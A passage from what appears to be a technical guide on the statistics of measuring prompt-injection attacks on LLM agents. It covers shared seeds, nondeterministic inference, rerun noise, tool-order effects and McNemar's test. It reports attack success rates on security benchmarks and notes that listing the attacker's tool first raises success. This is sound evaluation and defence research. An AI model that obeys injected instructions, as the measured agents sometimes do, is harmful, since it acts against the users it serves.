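The attack lowers success by 10 percentage points in both columns, because sharing a draw doesn't change either run's own probability. But it does reduce the variance of the difference, from 0.50 − 0.1² = 0.49 to 0.10 − 0.1² = 0.09. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 3 percentage points instead of 7. Independent draws would require about 544 pairs for the same standard error.

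### More than two tokens and the Gumbel-max method

Suppose the next token determines which of three tools the agent calls, although real models choose among many thousands of tokens. In the clean run, the probabilities are 0.6 for opening a file, 0.3 for querying the database and 0.1 for sending an email. The injection changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The simplest sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one whose interval contains the random draw u. The database query occupies 0.6 to 0.9 in the clean run and 0.5 to 0.8 in the attacked run. A shared draw of 0.55 therefore opens a file in the clean run and queries the database in the attacked run, even though the query has a probability of 0.3 in both. The two runs choose the same action for 80% of draws.

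The Gumbel-max method avoids much of this by giving each token its own random number:

1. For each token, draw a number v between 0 and 1 and compute g = −ln(−ln v). The result follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add g to the natural logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Pick the token with the largest sum.

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To couple two runs, the sampler uses the same g for the same token in both.

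| Next action | Shared g | Clean sum | Attacked sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 0.2 | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 |
| Query the database | 1.1 | −1.20 + 1.1 = −0.10 | −1.20 + 1.1 = −0.10 |
| Send an email | 0.4 | −2.30 + 0.4 = −1.90 | −1.61 + 0.4 = −1.21 |

Both runs query the database here. Over many draws they agree 87% of the time, compared with 41% for independent draws. No method can exceed 90%, because the injection moved 10% of the probability from one token to another, a share called the total variation distance (TV). *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) proves that Gumbel-max sampling agrees at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) of the time, or 82% here. It also finds that agreement often comes close to the maximum of 1 − TV on real language-model probabilities.

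The choice of sampler matters more with larger vocabularies. Mahale simulated samplers on made-up probabilities with a TV of 0.18, where the best possible agreement is 82%. The simple line method's agreement ranged from 0.4% to 63%, depending on the number of tokens and the shape of the probabilities. Sorting tokens by probability can make runs with a shared draw disagree more often than runs with independent draws. If an attack lowers success from 0.6 to 0.45, failure becomes the more likely token and moves to the front of the line. The runs then disagree 95% of the time, compared with 51% for independent draws.

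Since agreement depends on the sampler, a shared seed doesn't show what an individual attacked run would have done without the attack. Sharing a seed also changes any measure that counts disagreements in one direction. In the one-token example, the clean run succeeds and the attacked run fails in 10% of pairs with a shared draw and 30% without, although the attack is equally strong in both cases. Hu and colleagues' attack success rate has the same problem. For the earlier agent that picks at random among five items, it would fall from 16% to zero if a shared seed made both runs pick the same item.

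An attack can influence a run even when the attacked and clean runs give the same result. Mahale constructed a chain of steps in which a retrieval affects the result both directly and through a later step. In about one run in ten, the two effects cancelled exactly because of the shared random numbers.

### What coupling saves in practice

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues used shared Gumbel noise to compare models on the same questions. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, three compressed versions of the largest, and models from the Qwen and Mistral families. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). In the main experiments, each model answered each question with ten different seeds.

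On computer science questions from MMLU, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare the two smallest Llama models with a given accuracy by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models, which corresponds to cutting the variance to a quarter, and disappeared for very different models. Among eight Qwen models, shared noise reduced the number of samples by at least 10% for about 40% of pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval.

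These savings don't carry over directly to attacked and clean runs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave two models the same prompt, whereas an attack experiment gives one model two prompts. Using one model ensures that both runs share a vocabulary, which the method requires. But the savings depend on the two runs having similar next-token probabilities, and an attacker writes the injection to change those probabilities, so coupling works best for attacks that have little effect. Their study also required short answers, with one letter on MMLU and one number on GSM8K.

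*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) did study one model on two prompts. Its agent turns a request into settings for a simulated mobile network. To predict what would have happened under an edited request, the researchers reused the model's Gumbel noise and separately estimated the random conditions in the network. The average error in predicted data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the edited request. This is encouraging, but the agent only had to write one short configuration, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reusing the model's noise and how much from estimating the network's conditions.

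### Why the match fades in long runs

Suppose two coupled runs have a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each position. The chance that they are still identical is 0.99^100, or about 37%, after 100 tokens and below 1% after 500. Once they differ, each run continues from its own text, so their next-token probabilities move further apart.

The two runs also stop using the same random numbers for the same choices. The sampler assigns the numbers by position, so the 41st set goes to the 41st token in each run. That token might be part of a filename in the clean run and part of a sentence about the supposed compliance change in the attacked run. Sharing the numbers then does almost nothing to make the outcomes agree. Restarting the numbers at each agent step helps only while each step does the same job in both runs.

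Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, measured the benefit of sharing noise token by token on longer answers of up to 768 tokens. They compared versions of one small model from different stages of training. Sharing noise reduced the standard error to 83–88% of its value under independent sampling, so the same precision would take 23–32% fewer samples. These conditions were still favourable, since the versions received identical prompts and used no tools.

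Agent runs are longer, and each action changes what the agent reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, even with the same prompt. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment with a larger change. The researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. Over the next three steps, the actions in the original and altered runs matched only 22–28% of the time.

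Replaying an episode up to the injection (see the previous section) only delays the divergence. A shared seed can still help if the model decides whether to obey within a few tokens of reading the injection, but it is less likely to help if the model writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before its next tool call.

### What current interfaces offer

Commercial providers offer seeds mainly for repeating an identical request. In its *Advanced usage* guide, OpenAI promises only "some control towards deterministic outputs" in its Chat Completions interface. It tells developers to keep the seed, the prompt and all other settings the same. A user on OpenAI's forum points out, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in Chat Completions and that its newer Responses interface has none. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that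 responses can vary even when the seed and the server fingerprint match. Cohere still offers a seed but warns that updates to a model may invalidate it.

None of these promises covers two different prompts. An evaluator can send the same seed with the attacked and clean prompts, but can't assume that the provider's sampler will couple the runs.

Open-source servers are more useful because the evaluator can inspect the sampler. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) describes how version 0.23.0 of vLLM, a widely used server program, handles seeds. Each seeded request gets its own generator, so its random numbers don't depend on other requests in the batch. At every step the server draws one random number for each token in the vocabulary, in a way equivalent to Gumbel-max sampling. Two requests with the same seed therefore get the same noise at each step, whatever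 their prompts contain. A sampling seed has no effect on greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

Ali also found that when all the questions in one pass through MMLU shared a seed, a draw that favoured the letter B favoured it on every question. The proportions of A, B, C and D answers varied between passes 11.8 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.03 times when every answer had its own seed. The problem didn't show in the total number of correct answers, because a pass that favoured B gained on questions where B was right and lost on the others. The errors would not cancel if the attacker's item were always second in the list. Each repetition of each task should therefore have its own seed, shared by the attacked and clean runs in that pair.

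### Pairing by run or only by task

With one attacked and one clean run per task, those two runs form the pair. An evaluator who runs each task several times per arm can pair the runs in different ways. For example, the evaluator can match five attacked runs with five clean runs to form five pairs, or average each group and subtract one average from the other. Both methods give the same average effect, but they can give different standard errors.

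If environment seeds vary between repetitions, they justify pairing each attacked run with a specific clean run. For example, if seed 88 creates one vendor database and seed 89 another, the attacked run with seed 88 should be paired with the clean run that used the same database. If the environment is identical in all repetitions of a task, its seed gives no reason to prefer one way of pairing that task's runs over another.

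A shared sampling seed justifies pairing individual runs only if the sampler is known to couple different prompts and the outcome depends on a short piece of text. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses independent runs to compare agents with and without communication, but paired runs to test the effect of altering the model's internal activity. Each altered run has the same context and seed as its clean partner.

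For most agent experiments, and almost all on hosted models, pairing by task is safer than pairing by seed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model. Wang treats repeated answers to a question as interchangeable, so every answer from one arm can be compared with every answer from the other. Matching answers by run number would be arbitrary, because renumbering the runs could change the count of discordant pairs.

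A pilot can show whether sharing a sampling seed makes attacked and clean runs more alike. The evaluator runs each task five times per arm, with the same seeds in both arms and an unchanged environment, and counts how often attacked and clean runs with the same seed disagree. The evaluator then pairs each attacked run with the clean runs of the same task that used other seeds, and counts the disagreements again. If the disagreement rate is 31% with matching seeds and 32% without, the seed has little effect on whether the runs agree, and the main experiment should pair by task. If the rates are 12% and 32%, the seed has made the runs substantially more alike, and pairing run by run will make the estimate more precise.

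## Outcomes that change when nothing was changed

An evaluator can fix every seed, set the temperature to 0, and still see a task succeed in one run and fail in the next. The rerun floor is the share of tasks whose outcome changes when the same condition is rerun. Evaluators need this number for a paired experiment because the attacked and clean runs will have different outcomes on about that share of tasks even if the attack does nothing.

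### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, so the sampler uses no random numbers. But the probabilities can still shift slightly from run to run. A language model adds many numbers to compute each probability, and because computers round, the order of the additions affects the result. For example, in standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

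*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the order of addition varies with the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, may divide a long sum into different pieces for a small batch than for a large one, to keep all the GPU's cores busy. An answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server at that moment, although no information passes between their requests. A popular explanation is that the order depends on which core happens to finish first, but multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time.

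These rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City. When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In an agent's run, one different token can start the divergence described in the previous section.

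Outcomes can also change for reasons other than the batch. A server usually processes a prompt in bulk and generates its reply one token at a time, and Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that the two modes can group the same sum differently. Many servers also store the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another request starts with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared a small Llama model's raw token scores with and without such reuse. Under vLLM's default settings, the scores matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons. The two runs of a pair begin with the same long prompt, so the second may reuse results stored during the first, which is another reason to choose their order by coin toss.

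### The state of deterministic serving

The first batch-independent kernels were slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short requests to a small model took 26 seconds on standard vLLM and 55 seconds with the new kernels. One improvement reduced the 55 seconds to 42. vLLM and its competitor SGLang have since added deterministic modes. An environment variable turns on vLLM's mode, which the *Batch Invariance* guide still describes as a beta feature.

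*LLM-42* (January 2026) reports that a single request needing determinism forced its whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. That may be why people at the time used deterministic serving mainly for debugging. Newer designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) controls batch shapes and keeps the fast kernels, which gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-independent kernels. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times.

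The built-in modes work better for some models than for others. In Qin and colleagues' tests, vLLM's mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, with the same attention kernel, the scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batches and in none of 90 across different ways of dividing a long prompt. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models. Slightly different scores usually lead to the same token, so outcomes agree more often than scores do. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

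A simpler option for an evaluator with an open model is to process one request at a time. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, did this for seven open models on the 400 cases of Agent Security Bench, with temperature 0 and no reuse of stored results. Repeating the test on the same running server changed no outcomes for any model. One pass through the benchmark took between half an hour and about two and a half hours of GPU time, depending on the model.

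Customers of hosted models can't make these choices. Anthropic warns developers that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0. OpenAI promises only partial repeatability and expects to change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year.

### Restarted servers and updated models

A deterministic server reproduces its own results, but another server with the same settings may produce different ones. Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama 3.1 8B on the InjecAgent benchmark with two such servers. One had compiled its program from scratch, and the other had loaded a compiled copy from disk. Their outcomes differed on 116 of 397 cases, or 29%. The two servers probably selected different kernels, though the researchers didn't isolate the cause. Moving to a second machine changed 4 of 400 outcomes for one larger model and 23 for another.

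An evaluator who restarts the server between the clean arm and the attacked arm could create many discordant pairs. Both arms should run on the same server without a restart. If a restart is unavoidable, repeating some earlier clean runs first will show whether the restarted server reproduces them.

A rerun floor can also go out of date when a provider updates a hosted model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

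### How large the floor is

The table collects rerun floors from Bounite and Iklassov, who repeated whole runs, and from the *AgentDojo* replays by Jia and colleagues.

| Agent and benchmark | Conditions | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, Agent Security Bench | one request at a time, temperature 0 | none |
| Four agents, Agent Security Bench | requests in batches | 1.4–6.3% |
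| Gemini 4 Argon, Agent Security Bench | hosted | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Agent Security Bench | hosted | 13.8% |
| Both Gemini models, 35 *AgentDojo* cases | hosted | none |
| K2-Horizon-375B, 35 *AgentDojo* cases | hosted | 10 of 35 |
| Open models without reasoning, *AgentDojo* | random sampling | 1–10% |
| Open models with reasoning, *AgentDojo* | random sampling | 6–35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AgentDojo* | hosted, random sampling | 23% without reasoning, 19% with it |

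The same Gemini models have a substantial floor on one benchmark and none on part of another, so a floor can't be carried over from one benchmark to the next. It depends on how many tasks have an uncertain outcome. If a task succeeds with probability p, two independent runs disagree when the first succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse:

probability of disagreement = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

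If a task succeeds with probability p, two independent runs under the same conditions have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99. The average of this probability over all tasks is the floor, the share of outcomes expected to differ when nothing was changed. A floor of 10% could mean that a fifth of the tasks succeed half the time and the rest always give the same outcome, or that every task has a success probability of about 0.05 or 0.95.

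Reasoning raises the floor for most of Jia and colleagues' agents because it leaves more of the outcome open when the agent reads the injection. They measure this with V, the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between episodes and not between continuations of the same episode. If V is 1, every episode always ends the same way. Combining V with the overall rate y at which the agent follows the injection gives the floor:

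rerun floor = 2y(1 − y)(1 − V).

For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, y was 0.42 and V was 0.91, which gives a floor of 4%. With reasoning, y fell to 0.32 and V to 0.62, which raises the floor to 17%. A small Nvidia Nemotron model with reasoning had y = 0.51 and V = 0.30, which gives a floor of 35%, the top of the table's range. These floors exclude differences that could arise before the agent read the injection, so complete runs may disagree more often.

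Outcomes vary so much between identical runs that one run is weak evidence about an individual task. For a majority vote to identify a task's more likely outcome with 90% probability, Jia and colleagues needed 3 to 11 runs per task for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on three of the four suites, and 17 for the Nemotron model. Overall attack success rates varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between runs, but that is still enough to make a small comparison unreliable. On the travel suite, reasoning lowered the attack success rate by 4.6 percentage points, but 14% of comparisons based on single runs showed an increase, and 25% showed less than half the effect.

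### A seed that nobody set

Some variation comes from the test program. Most benchmarks are written in Python, which can store names in a set, a structure with no fixed order. The order in which a program reads the names back depends on the hash seed, a random number that Python draws at startup, independently of the model's sampling and the environment.

Agent Security Bench puts the names of an agent's legitimate tools and the attacker's tool into such a set, then lists the tools for the agent in the order the set returns them. In one case, the agent plays a psychological counsellor with two legitimate tools and an attacker's tool named DiagnosisManipulation. Bounite and Iklassov ran this case with Llama 3.1 8B on the same deterministic server under two hash seeds, and the attack failed under one and succeeded under the other. Of the 400 cases they ran, 59 had different outcomes under the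 two seeds, including this one. Repeating either run with the same seed reproduced all 400 outcomes.

| Agent | Outcomes that differ between two hash seeds, on average | Outcomes that differ between any of the seeds tried | Range of the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 27.2% (5 seeds) | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 16.8% (4 seeds) | 1.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0% | 11.0% (4 seeds) | 2.5 points |
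| Mistral Nemo 12B | 5.1% | 8.9% (4 seeds) | 2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 6.0% (3 seeds) | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 5.8% (6 seeds) | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 4.2% (4 seeds) | 1.5 points |

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest difference between two seeds, with different outcomes on 17.0% of the cases. Most of these changes don't show up in the attack success rate because some attacks start to work as others stop working. For example, Gemma 3 27B had an attack success rate of 8.2% under each of two seeds, even though the outcomes differed on 7.0% of the cases.

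There is strong evidence that tool order is responsible. Bounite and Iklassov compared the same case under two hash seeds 20,770 times. In 5,439 of these comparisons, both seeds produced the same tool order, and the outcome never differed. All 1,313 changed outcomes were among the other 15,331 comparisons, where the tool order differed. As a control, they used InjecAgent, which lists its tools in a fixed order, and a new hash seed changed none of its 397 outcomes.

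Sorting the tools alphabetically stops the variation, but in Agent Security Bench it always puts the attacker's tool first. The attacker's tools all have names like DiagnosisManipulation, the legitimate ones are in lower case with underscores, and computers sort capitals before lower-case letters. With the sorted list, 193 of the 400 attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, compared with 118 when the list was reversed. The attack success rates of two other agents rose by 6.5 and 6.6 points, and those of the remaining four changed by at most 2.5. Rankings also changed, and the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B was 0.4 points with the reversed list and 12.6 points with the sorted one.

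Bounite and Iklassov solve this by shuffling the tools separately for each case, using a recorded random key. The same key gives the same order whatever the hash seed, and changing the hash seed no longer changed any outcome for any agent. The outcomes still depend on the key, since the tools have to appear in some order, but the evaluator now controls that order and can average over several keys, as the section on permutation tests explains.

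The attacked and clean runs in each pair should use the same key. But if an attacker could choose the tool's position, averaging over random positions would understate the danger. The relevant figure for Llama 3.1 8B would then be the 48.2% success rate when the attacker's tool comes first.

### The worst-case margin

Bounite and Iklassov use a margin test to determine how large an effect must be before tool order, or some other incidental detail, can't explain it. They developed the test to compare agents with and without a defence, but it works equally well for attacked and clean arms.

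1. Run both arms under one hash seed, then run both again under a second seed chosen in advance or at random.
2. For each arm, find the share of tasks whose outcome differs between its two runs.
3. Add the two shares to get the margin.
4. Attribute the effect to the attack or defence only if the difference between the arms is larger than the margin under both seeds.

The reasoning needs only counting. One changed outcome among n tasks moves an arm's success rate by 1/n, so the rate can't move by more than the share of outcomes that changed. If a different seed changes at most a share m_A of the outcomes in arm A and m_B in arm B, then

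change in the difference between the arms ≤ m_A + m_B.

An effect larger than this sum, the margin, keeps its sign even if every changed outcome counts against it. In the Llama example, 59 outcomes changed without a defence and 44 with one, so the margin is 103/400, or 25.8 points. The defence, which repeated the user's task after each tool output, lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under the other. A different defence, which wraps a warning around the task, lowered the rate for Mistral Nemo 12B by 26.2 and 25.1 points, against a margin of 6.2. The effect exceeded the margin in five of 18 combinations of agent and defence.

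The test is very strict. Repeating the task lowered the attack success rate of Qwen3-32B by 18.5 and 16.0 points. The seed is a poor explanation for the drop, since this agent's rate had moved by only 1.8 points across four seeds, but the effect still fails the test because it is smaller than the margin of 21.0 points. The margin allows for all the changed outcomes going in one direction. Sorting came close to this with Llama 3.1 8B, where 84 of the 93 changed outcomes went the same way, though it seems far-fetched for a randomly drawn seed. The allowance also matters when someone with an interest in the result picks the seed. If the evaluator draws the seeds or keys at random, the permutation tests in a later section can detect much smaller effects. One such test, with eight fresh keys, confirmed that repeating the task lowers the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, by 4.8 points.

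Half the margin is enough to cover just the mixtures of the two measured runs, where each task takes its outcome from one run or the other. The average of the two effects then has to exceed half the margin. Even the full margin does not protect against details that change more outcomes than the second seed did. This can easily happen, since in the table above, trying more seeds always uncovered more cases that depend on the seed.

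### Reproducible results that prove little

Fixing the hash seed and serving the model deterministically makes a result reproducible, so anyone who repeats the run gets the same numbers. An effect is attributable, in Bounite and Iklassov's sense, if it is too large for incidental details to explain. A perfect rerun doesn't establish this, because it repeats one arbitrary choice of those details. The paper that introduced Agent Security Bench reports 39 effects of the same three kinds of defence, each from a single value. Of these, 32 are no larger than 5.0 points, the most that the hash seed alone moved an agent's attack success rate in Bounite and Iklassov's runs. The models were different, so this doesn't show that the published effects are wrong, but a reader can't rule out that they are.

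This confusion is especially easy to fall into in a paired experiment with a rerun floor of zero, where a clean run always ends the same way. The attack caused every discordant pair in the narrow sense that the inserted text was the only difference. But a harmless comment in the same place might have flipped many of the same tasks, as the harmless rewordings in Chen and colleagues' noise floor audit did. Identical reruns on a deterministic server therefore can't supply the baseline for chance. The evaluator has to vary something harmless, such as the wording of the control text or the order of the tools, and count how many outcomes change.

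### What the floor does to a paired test

Suppose an attack has no effect, and each task succeeds with probability p in both arms. Subtracting the clean outcome from the attacked one gives +1 with probability p(1 − p), −1 with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0 and the variance is 2p(1 − p), which is the task's contribution to the floor. If tasks vary independently, the difference between the two arms over n pairs therefore has

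standard deviation = √(floor / n).

With 400 pairs and a floor of 10%, about 40 pairs are discordant by chance, roughly 20 in each direction. The standard deviation of the difference is √(0.10/400), or 1.6 percentage points, so the difference falls within about 3 points of zero in 95% of such experiments. The standard deviation would be 1.9 points at Gemini 3.8 Flash's floor of 13.8%, and 3.0 points at a floor of 35%.

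This noise is symmetric, so it doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes real effects harder to detect. If an attack breaks 12 of the 400 tasks, and those 12 always succeed otherwise, then without the noise all 12 discordant pairs go in the same direction. That would happen by chance about once in 2,000 experiments. With 40 chance disagreements added, split evenly, the count becomes 32 against 20, and the p-value from McNemar's test, which the next section derives, is about 0.13.

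Bounite and Iklassov measured the loss with an artificial defence that stopped a randomly chosen set of attacks, enough to lower attack success by 3 points. They then applied McNemar's test to one run of 400 cases per arm, with a different key in each arm.

| Agent | Outcomes that differ between two keys | How often the test found the 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 74.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 5.1% | 53.5% |
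| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 29.5% |

All the comparisons for an agent came from the same twelve runs, so the percentages are illustrative, but the number of tasks and the size of the effect were the same in all three rows.

An attack can have an effect even when the share of discordant pairs is about equal to the floor. In the previous section's one-token example, the attack lowered success from 60% to 50%. With independent draws, the attacked and clean runs disagreed 50% of the time, while two clean runs would disagree 48% of the time. The 10-point drop shows clearly only when we count which run succeeded in the pairs that disagreed.

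### Noise in only one arm

Random disturbances cancel in the average only if they affect both arms equally. Suppose an attack does nothing, each task's outcome is otherwise fixed, and 80% of tasks succeed. If an overloaded server flips the outcome of a random 10% of runs, the success rate becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If this happens in both arms, the average difference between them is still zero. If it happens only in the attacked runs, the attack appears to lower the success rate by 6 percentage points.

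Technical failures cause the same bias when they are more common in one arm. One of the defences in Agent Security Bench puts markers around the user's task. With this defence, the software that formats messages for Mistral Nemo 12B rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without it. The benchmark counts a rejected case as a failed attack, so the measured attack success rate barely changed, from 30.5% without the defence to 30.0% with it. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the rate rose from 30.3% to 35.6%. Bounite and Iklassov mark rejected cases as inconclusive and report their share next to the attack success rate.

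A higher floor in the attacked arm can be an effect of the attack rather than a fault in the experiment. An agent that never emails bank details in clean runs has a floor of zero for that outcome, while an attack that works half the time gives the attacked arm a floor of up to 50%. The evaluator has to separate this variation from disturbances caused by the server, the schedule or the scorer, so it helps to know the floor of each arm. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran their unmodified agents three times to estimate the noise, then repeated nine of the modified configurations to check whether the modification had increased it. They found no distinguishable increase in eight and used the larger noise estimate for the ninth.

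### Comparing clean runs with clean runs

The best way to rehearse a paired experiment is to run it where the true difference is known to be zero. Kaplan calls this a null test and compares it to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading twice for the same object. The procedure for attacked and clean runs could look like this.

1. Run the clean arm twice and treat one copy as if it were the attacked arm, with the same random ordering, retries, limits and scorer as in the main experiment.
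2. Compare the logs. The system prompts, tool lists and starting states should match exactly. A mismatch reveals a random choice that nobody recorded.
3. Count the tasks that only the first copy completed and those that only the second did. Their sum divided by the number of tasks is the rerun floor. The difference should be small compared with √(floor/n).
4. Apply the planned statistical test. It should give a p-value below 0.05 in at most about 5% of such comparisons.
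5. Repeat the comparison with one incidental detail changed, such as the hash seed, the tool order or the server.
6. Run the attacked arm twice as well, to find its own floor.

If a language model scores the runs, scoring the same transcripts twice shows how much of the noise floor comes from the judge. In Kaplan's study of two small open models, most of the noise came from the model under test. But a judge that answers an identical question consistently may still change its answer when the question is presented differently. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven models to approve or block 98 proposed tool calls. Two answers from the same model differed in at most 2.8% of comparisons when nothing changed, and in 3–47% when only the order of the evidence changed.

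One clean-against-clean comparison can reveal a gross fault but not a subtle one. With 400 tasks and a floor of 10%, a bias of 2 points would usually go unnoticed. It takes many comparisons to find out whether the test gives too many false alarms. Bounite and Iklassov had 52 pairs of undefended runs that differed only in the hash seed. Under McNemar's test, 3 of them differed significantly at the 5% level, close to the 2.6 expected. But the 52 pairs came from only 30 runs, and pairs that share a run aren't independent, so the researchers conclude that the result neither shows nor excludes a problem. With separate keys for each case, 3 of 198 pairs differed significantly.

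A more sensitive check found evidence that cases did not vary independently. If they did, an arm's success rate should have a variance of floor/(2n), half the variance of the difference between two arms. Across the seven agents, the variance between hash seeds was on average 1.7 times this prediction. Simulations with independent cases produced a ratio that high only 1.6% of the time. With separate keys for each case, the ratio was 0.9.

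The excess arises because one hash seed determines the order of every set in the program. In Agent Security Bench, 40 cases share the same two legitimate tools, so a seed that places those two early will tend to put the attacker's tool last in many of the 40. Their outcomes then vary together, as the answers did when every multiple-choice question shared a sampling seed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the attack success rate was 2.1 points across hash seeds, while the formula for independent cases predicts 1.3. Using the smaller number in a test makes some of this shared variation look like an effect of the attack. As with sampling seeds, the remedy is to draw a separate hash seed for each task and use it in both runs of the pair.

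## McNemar's test for one run per arm

The rerun floor is the share of pairs that will be discordant by chance. The evaluator then has to judge whether the discordant pairs fall on one side more often than chance would explain. When each task has one attacked run and one clean run, the standard method is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks once in each arm and records whether the agent completed them.

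| | Attacked run completes | Attacked run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run completes | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Clean run fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The agent completed 80% of the tasks in the clean arm and 70% in the attacked arm. The two runs had the same outcome in 82 pairs. The other 18 pairs are discordant, and the test uses only those. Let b be the number of tasks that only the clean run completed, here 14, and c the number that only the attacked run completed, here 4.

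The two completion rates alone are not enough for the test. Rates of 80% and 70% on 100 tasks could come from 10 discordant pairs, all in one direction, with a p-value of 0.002. They could also come from 50 discordant pairs split 30 to 20, with a p-value of 0.20. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper prints only the rates, so b and c belong in every results table.

### From coin tosses to a p-value

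As the previous section showed, if the attack does nothing, a task is as likely to succeed only in the clean run as only in the attacked run, however easy or hard it is. Each discordant pair is therefore equally likely to fall either way, and b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin:

probability that b = k, given n discordant pairs = C(n, k) / 2^n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. This is the binomial distribution with probability one half.

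Eighteen tosses have 2^18 = 262,144 equally likely sequences, and 4,048 of them contain four or fewer tails. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 in this direction is therefore 1.54%. An attack could also have raised completion, so the two-sided test doubles this probability to p = 0.031.

Kartsonaki and Cox (2020), in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, describe a derivation that needs no probability model of the agent. The null hypothesis is now that every run would have ended the same way with or without the attack. If the evaluator tossed a coin in each pair to decide which run got the attack, every assignment of labels was equally likely. Swapping the labels of a concordant pair leaves the table unchanged, while swapping those of a discordant pair moves that pair from one discordant cell to the other. The coin tosses supply all the randomness the test needs. Kartsonaki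 and Cox call this argument powerful but limited, because it leads to a test but does not naturally lead to an estimate of the effect's size.

The test detects a net effect. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) uses it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it, and notes that accuracy has fallen if and only if a changed answer is more likely to have gone from right to wrong than the reverse. If an attack causes 20 tasks to fail and 20 others to succeed, the p-value is 1, even though 40 outcomes changed. To detect changes that cancel out, an evaluator has to compare the number of discordant pairs with the rerun floor.

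Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because only a decline matters to them. On the 100-task example, it gives p = 0.015. For attacks, the two-sided test is safer because planted text sometimes raises completion, as it did for the phone agents described earlier. Choosing the one-sided test after seeing the direction of the difference would double the false-alarm rate.

The formula also sets a minimum. If all n discordant pairs fall the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^n. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so an exact p-value below 0.05 takes at least six discordant pairs, however many tasks the evaluator ran. Every pair that falls the other way raises the requirement:

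| Pairs in the minority direction | Pairs needed in the majority direction for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 |

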